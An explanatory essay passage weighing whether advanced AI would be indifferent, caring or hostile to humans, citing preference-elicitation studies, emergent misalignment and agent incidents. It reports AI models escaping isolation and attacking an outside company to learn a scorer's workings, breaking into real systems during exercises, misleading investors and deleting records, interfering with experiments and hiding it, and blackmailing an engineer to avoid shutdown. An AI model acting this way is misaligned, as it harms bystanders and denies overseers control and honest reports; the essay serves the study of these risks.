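Elon Musk has suggested that an AI built to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because they are an interesting part of it. Life on Earth has been evolving for billions of years, and an AI that destroyed it would lose information it might never recover. Human history is also unfinished, so no archive could contain all of it.

An AI could be curious about people and still fit the assumption of full indifference, as long as it didn't also want them to do well. A paperclip maximizer might study people because their brains contain useful tricks for designing computers. That interest would be instrumental and would probably end once the AI had learned the tricks. Another AI might want knowledge for its own sake. It would still be indifferent to people's welfare if its score depended only on what it learned, just as a scientist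 might record the course of a disease without wanting the patient to recover.

An AI doesn't need eight billion people to learn about humans. A random sample of 10,000 is enough to measure how common a trait is to within about one percentage point. A million would reduce the error to about a tenth of a point, and the remaining billions would add very little. The AI could also study scans of people's brains. Studying rare individuals and whole societies would justify keeping more people, but the AI would weigh each addition against other uses for the same resources.

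Curiosity about humans would sometimes give an AI a reason to treat them well. A biologist who wants to know how wolves live in the wild will try not to disturb them, and an AI that wanted to see what humanity would do next might stay out of sight. But another biologist may cage wolves to test a drug. Many questions about humans would be easier to answer by experiment, and an AI that cared only about the answers would not object to hurting people to get them.

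An AI that keeps people to study them is paying close attention to them, so this argument conflicts with the idea that it would ignore them. Bender, in his cave, doesn't watch the city or decide how many people should live in it. A curious AI would have to decide what its subjects may know, where they may go and whether they may build another superintelligence. It could give them long and comfortable lives, which would count as leaving humans alone under the definition used here. But they would depend on its continued interest, and it could end the study once it had learned what it wanted to know.

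## What current AI systems show about indifference

Forecasts of what a superintelligence would do to people depend on guesses about what it will want, but researchers can at least study existing AI systems. The most capable ones are mostly language models, which, unlike the sand-counter and the paperclip maximizer, have no final goal written into them.

Developers make such a model in roughly three steps. They first train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing, which lets it draw on human attitudes of every kind. Then they train it to answer as one character, a helpful and considerate assistant. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning on tasks with results that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The rewards in this last step depend on those results and may not reflect how they affect other people.

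Anthropic has published a "constitution" describing the character it wants its Claude models to have. A passage reproduced in *Constitutional adapters* (2026) compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients ask for but "won't violate safety codes that protect others". Claude is supposed to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, and whether Claude would cause it directly. A model that fully matched this description would not be indifferent to bystanders.

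A model may also learn roles in training that nobody intended it to play. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic argues that models trained on science fiction, in which AIs often rebel when someone tries to switch them off, may repeat the pattern under pressure. If that is right, a model could presumably also learn to act like a mind that has lost interest in people.

### What would tell the attitudes apart

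Caring, indifferent and hostile agents rank outcomes differently, so they should also respond differently in three situations:

| Situation | Caring | Indifferent | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two outcomes differ only in how people fare | Prefers the one that is better for people | Has no preference | Prefers the one that is worse for people |
| Two plans work equally well, and one hurts a bystander | Picks the harmless plan | Picks either | Picks the harmful plan |
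| The only plan that works hurts a bystander | Gives up if the harm is bad enough | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Researchers most often create the third situation, but they can't use it to tell indifference from hostility. They also can't use it to tell indifference from slight concern unless they vary the size of the harm. A model might also refuse to hurt people because training gave it a habit of refusing, without ranking outcomes at all.

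### Asking models to choose

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the first situation by asking 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 short descriptions of outcomes. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would have no measured preference.

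They then gave every outcome x an average score μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. If the gap is 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The scores fitted the answers of larger models better. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

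To compare human lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores for different numbers of people in each country:

U(N) = a × ln N + b

A model that was strictly indifferent to these lives would have a flat curve, with *a* equal to zero and the same *b* for every country. The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it valued ten American lives about as much as one Japanese life, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny preferring one country's people if asked directly.

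These results are disturbing, but they look more like badly distributed concern than indifference. The logarithm also means that each doubling of N adds the same amount, so going from one life to two counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If the curve held for much larger numbers, which nobody has shown, a mind that acted on it would have surprisingly little reason to save billions of people once it had saved a few thousand.

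The ten-to-one ratio means that nationality affects the score as much as a tenfold change in the number of lives, but it doesn't show how large either effect is. Suppose a is only 0.1 for both countries and the square root in the first formula equals 1. The gap between one Japanese and one American life is then 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, so the model would choose the Japanese life about 59% of the time. It would also choose ten American lives over one only about 59% of the time. A weak preference about nationality can therefore produce a large ratio if the number of lives also has little effect on the model's choices.

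Another problem with forcing an answer is that the model can't reject the question, as a person who thinks all lives are equal would want to. Mazeika and colleagues did check whether the scores also predict what models answer in their own words, such as when asked which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time, though this still tests only what models say they would do.

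### From a preference to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, studied how well such choices predict behavior. They tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on 252 conflicts made by combining 14 goals with 18 harms. In each conflict, the model could achieve its goal only by doing the harm. The stakes ranged from short delays to a hundred deaths.

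They first had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, which gave each goal an importance G and each harm a severity H. They then used these numbers to predict its choice in each conflict:

D = α + β₁ × G − β₂ × H

D is the log-odds of choosing the harmful action, so 0 means a 50% chance and 2 means about 88%. The formula explained 56% of the variation in conflicts the researchers had not used to fit it. The importance of the goal alone explained only 23%, and the severity of the harm alone explained 30%.

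The model was therefore more likely to refuse as the harm became worse, which strict indifference does not predict. The effect could come from a general habit of refusing certain kinds of request, such as requests to deceive people. But adding the category of harm to the formula raised the share explained only to 59%, so such a habit is unlikely to account for most of the effect. The model still chose harm almost every time in 135 of the 252 conflicts.

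When the model had to act immediately after its one-word choice, it almost always acted in line with that choice. The researchers sometimes inserted the choice themselves to see what the model would do. The model carried out the harm about 98% of the time when the choice was to harm, and about 3% of the time when the choice was to refuse.

The way they presented the conflict had a much larger effect. Jaipersaud and Creager put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional scenarios, which lowered D by roughly 7.5, enough to reduce the rate at which the model chose harm in a conflict from 99% to about 5%. The form of the answer also affected the model's apparent concern for the victim. With the scenario held fixed, the average rate of harm was 38% when the model chose between two labels, 48% when it described its next action in a sentence, and 74% when it had to issue a command to a software tool.

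In the most realistic version, the model had to find the facts by searching a mailbox. It took the harmful action in 3% of runs and refused in about 13%, while the other 84% ended with neither. Among the runs that reached a decision, roughly one in six was harmful. A more capable model might reach a decision far more often, and so do more harm even if it were no more indifferent to people.

This careful work separates failing to act from declining to act, which a single rate of harm cannot do. But it covers only one fairly old model, and another language model classified most of the answers. One of the researchers checked 30 of the mailbox runs by hand and agreed with the classification in 25.

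### Hostility from narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. Some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code and said that AIs should enslave humans, which no one would expect from an indifferent machine. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*. It did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on computer security.

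An agent that only wanted to write flawed code would have no reason to recommend enslaving anyone. If asked about dinner, it would ideally give a recipe or more flawed code. A plausible explanation for such recommendations is that someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is usually malicious, and that training on this behaviour strengthens the whole character. The control in which the flawed code was requested for a security class supports this, because asking for bad code to teach with is not malicious.

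Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven because the same model answers some questions much worse than others. They found that a model's internal activity while reading a question before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. This correlation fits the idea that the training brings out something the model had already learned, but does not prove it.

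A model that expresses hatred does not necessarily have harming people as a goal, just as an actor who plays a murderer need not want to kill anyone. If the model also controls machinery, however, it may do harm either way. The result makes hostility seem more likely. Hostile goals should be rare among all possible goals, because few goals involve humans at all, but a language model is trained on a great deal of hateful human writing, so careless training may produce a hostile character more easily than an indifferent one.

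### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest real case to harm without malice came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security exercises. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine the agents' records. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how an automated scorer would judge their work, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for another way to pass.

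METR examined the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 cited information about the scorer, which was the main reason for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. METR listed no wish to hurt Hugging Face or its users among the reasons. The company had something that might be useful to the agents, as the valley is useful to the engineer in Hawking's example.

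The agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, and some asked in their reasoning whether it was ethical, but this rarely limited what they did. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents already in contact with one another several hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. A few agents held back. One refused to take part, another avoided steps that could have disrupted the company's machines, and a third persuaded other agents not to email a stranger under false pretences.

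Some agents were far more considerate towards each other than towards outsiders. They risked their own chances of a passing score to get information for the others. An agent that wanted only its own score would not do this, so "indifferent" describes at most their attitude to outsiders. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, so their concern for one another may have come from training. Perhaps nothing in their training had made Hugging Face's interests matter to them in the same way. Pursuing a goal that omits something people value can destroy that thing, as in the example of the factories and the habitat.

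METR's finding about motive is uncertain. The records were far too long for people to read, so METR used other AI agents to classify the reasons and did not have time to check the results carefully. These classifiers often adopted the point of view of whatever they were reading, which may have made the attackers look better than they were. The classifiers also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out what drives its behaviour. The evidence against a hostile motive is fairly good, because hundreds of agents wrote at length about the scorer. The evidence is weaker on whether the attackers gave Hugging Face no weight or too little.

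### What happens when the harm becomes obvious

New information can help distinguish those two possibilities, just as a passenger's shout distinguished the caring driver from the indifferent one. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own models after four incidents in which they broke into outside organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected.

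In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. The researchers showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real in only about 1% of its steps.

The researchers reran the incident from a point just before the model settled on a harmful plan, and added signs that the target was real. The model wrote that the target might be real more often, rising from about 11% of runs to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. When the researchers added explicit evidence that the target was a live machine on the public internet, the model no longer used its original method in any run, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the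 same thing.

An agent that gave no weight to outsiders would perhaps not stop at all. The model's behaviour looks more like slight concern, or a rule against attacking real targets, combined with a strong tendency to finish what it has started. That tendency also affected how it followed instructions. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. An indifferent model could also stop because its orders were to attack a fictional company, and attacking a real machine might not fulfil them.

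In other experiments, the same model can look indifferent to people in one run and protective of them in another. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models in simulated jobs. In one, GPT-5.5 works for the founder of a company that is closing down, and the files record a $35,000 payment to him. In the first run, the model sent investors a misleading figure and removed the record of the payment when he asked. In the second, it refused to send the figure. In the third, it sent the figure, found stronger evidence of fraud, and then warned the investors even though the founder had told it to take no further action.

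Concern can itself lead a model to defy people. In another of these simulations, a team planned an experiment that might leave an AI unable to say it withdrew its consent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates do not show how often models behave this way in ordinary use.

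### How far present behaviour can be trusted

A model may express concern in conversation and still not act on it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models from several companies took harmful steps in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now thinks its own models did this largely because their training for good behaviour consisted mostly of conversations and included no independent work with software tools.

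Models can also treat a test differently from real work. In its original blackmail experiments, Anthropic found that a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real, which suggests that it was behaving well for the examiners. Two later Anthropic models showed the opposite pattern in a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. They did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which suggests that they excused the harm as make-believe. Neither pattern would be a safe basis for predicting what a model does when nobody can check.

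Those later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs of the simulated copy, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Conduct towards bystanders can therefore differ greatly between models from the same company, so any one model's conduct is weak evidence about a superintelligence that somebody may build later by other methods.

The two cases also differ in what the AI has to gain from behaving well. Today's models depend on people for electricity, hardware and further training, and their developers can withdraw them. Even an indifferent AI would then have good reasons to behave well, just as the mining AI ran a clinic while it needed miners. Nobody has been able to observe a model that didn't need people and that people couldn't withdraw.

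Trends across models of different sizes cannot show what a superintelligence would value after it had thought through the mixture of human attitudes and trained habits it started with. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by force, which is encouraging. They also found that larger models were less willing to have their values changed, which would be good if those values were right and bad if they were slightly wrong. The researchers measured both trends by asking models to choose between descriptions, and even the largest models were still far from superintelligent.
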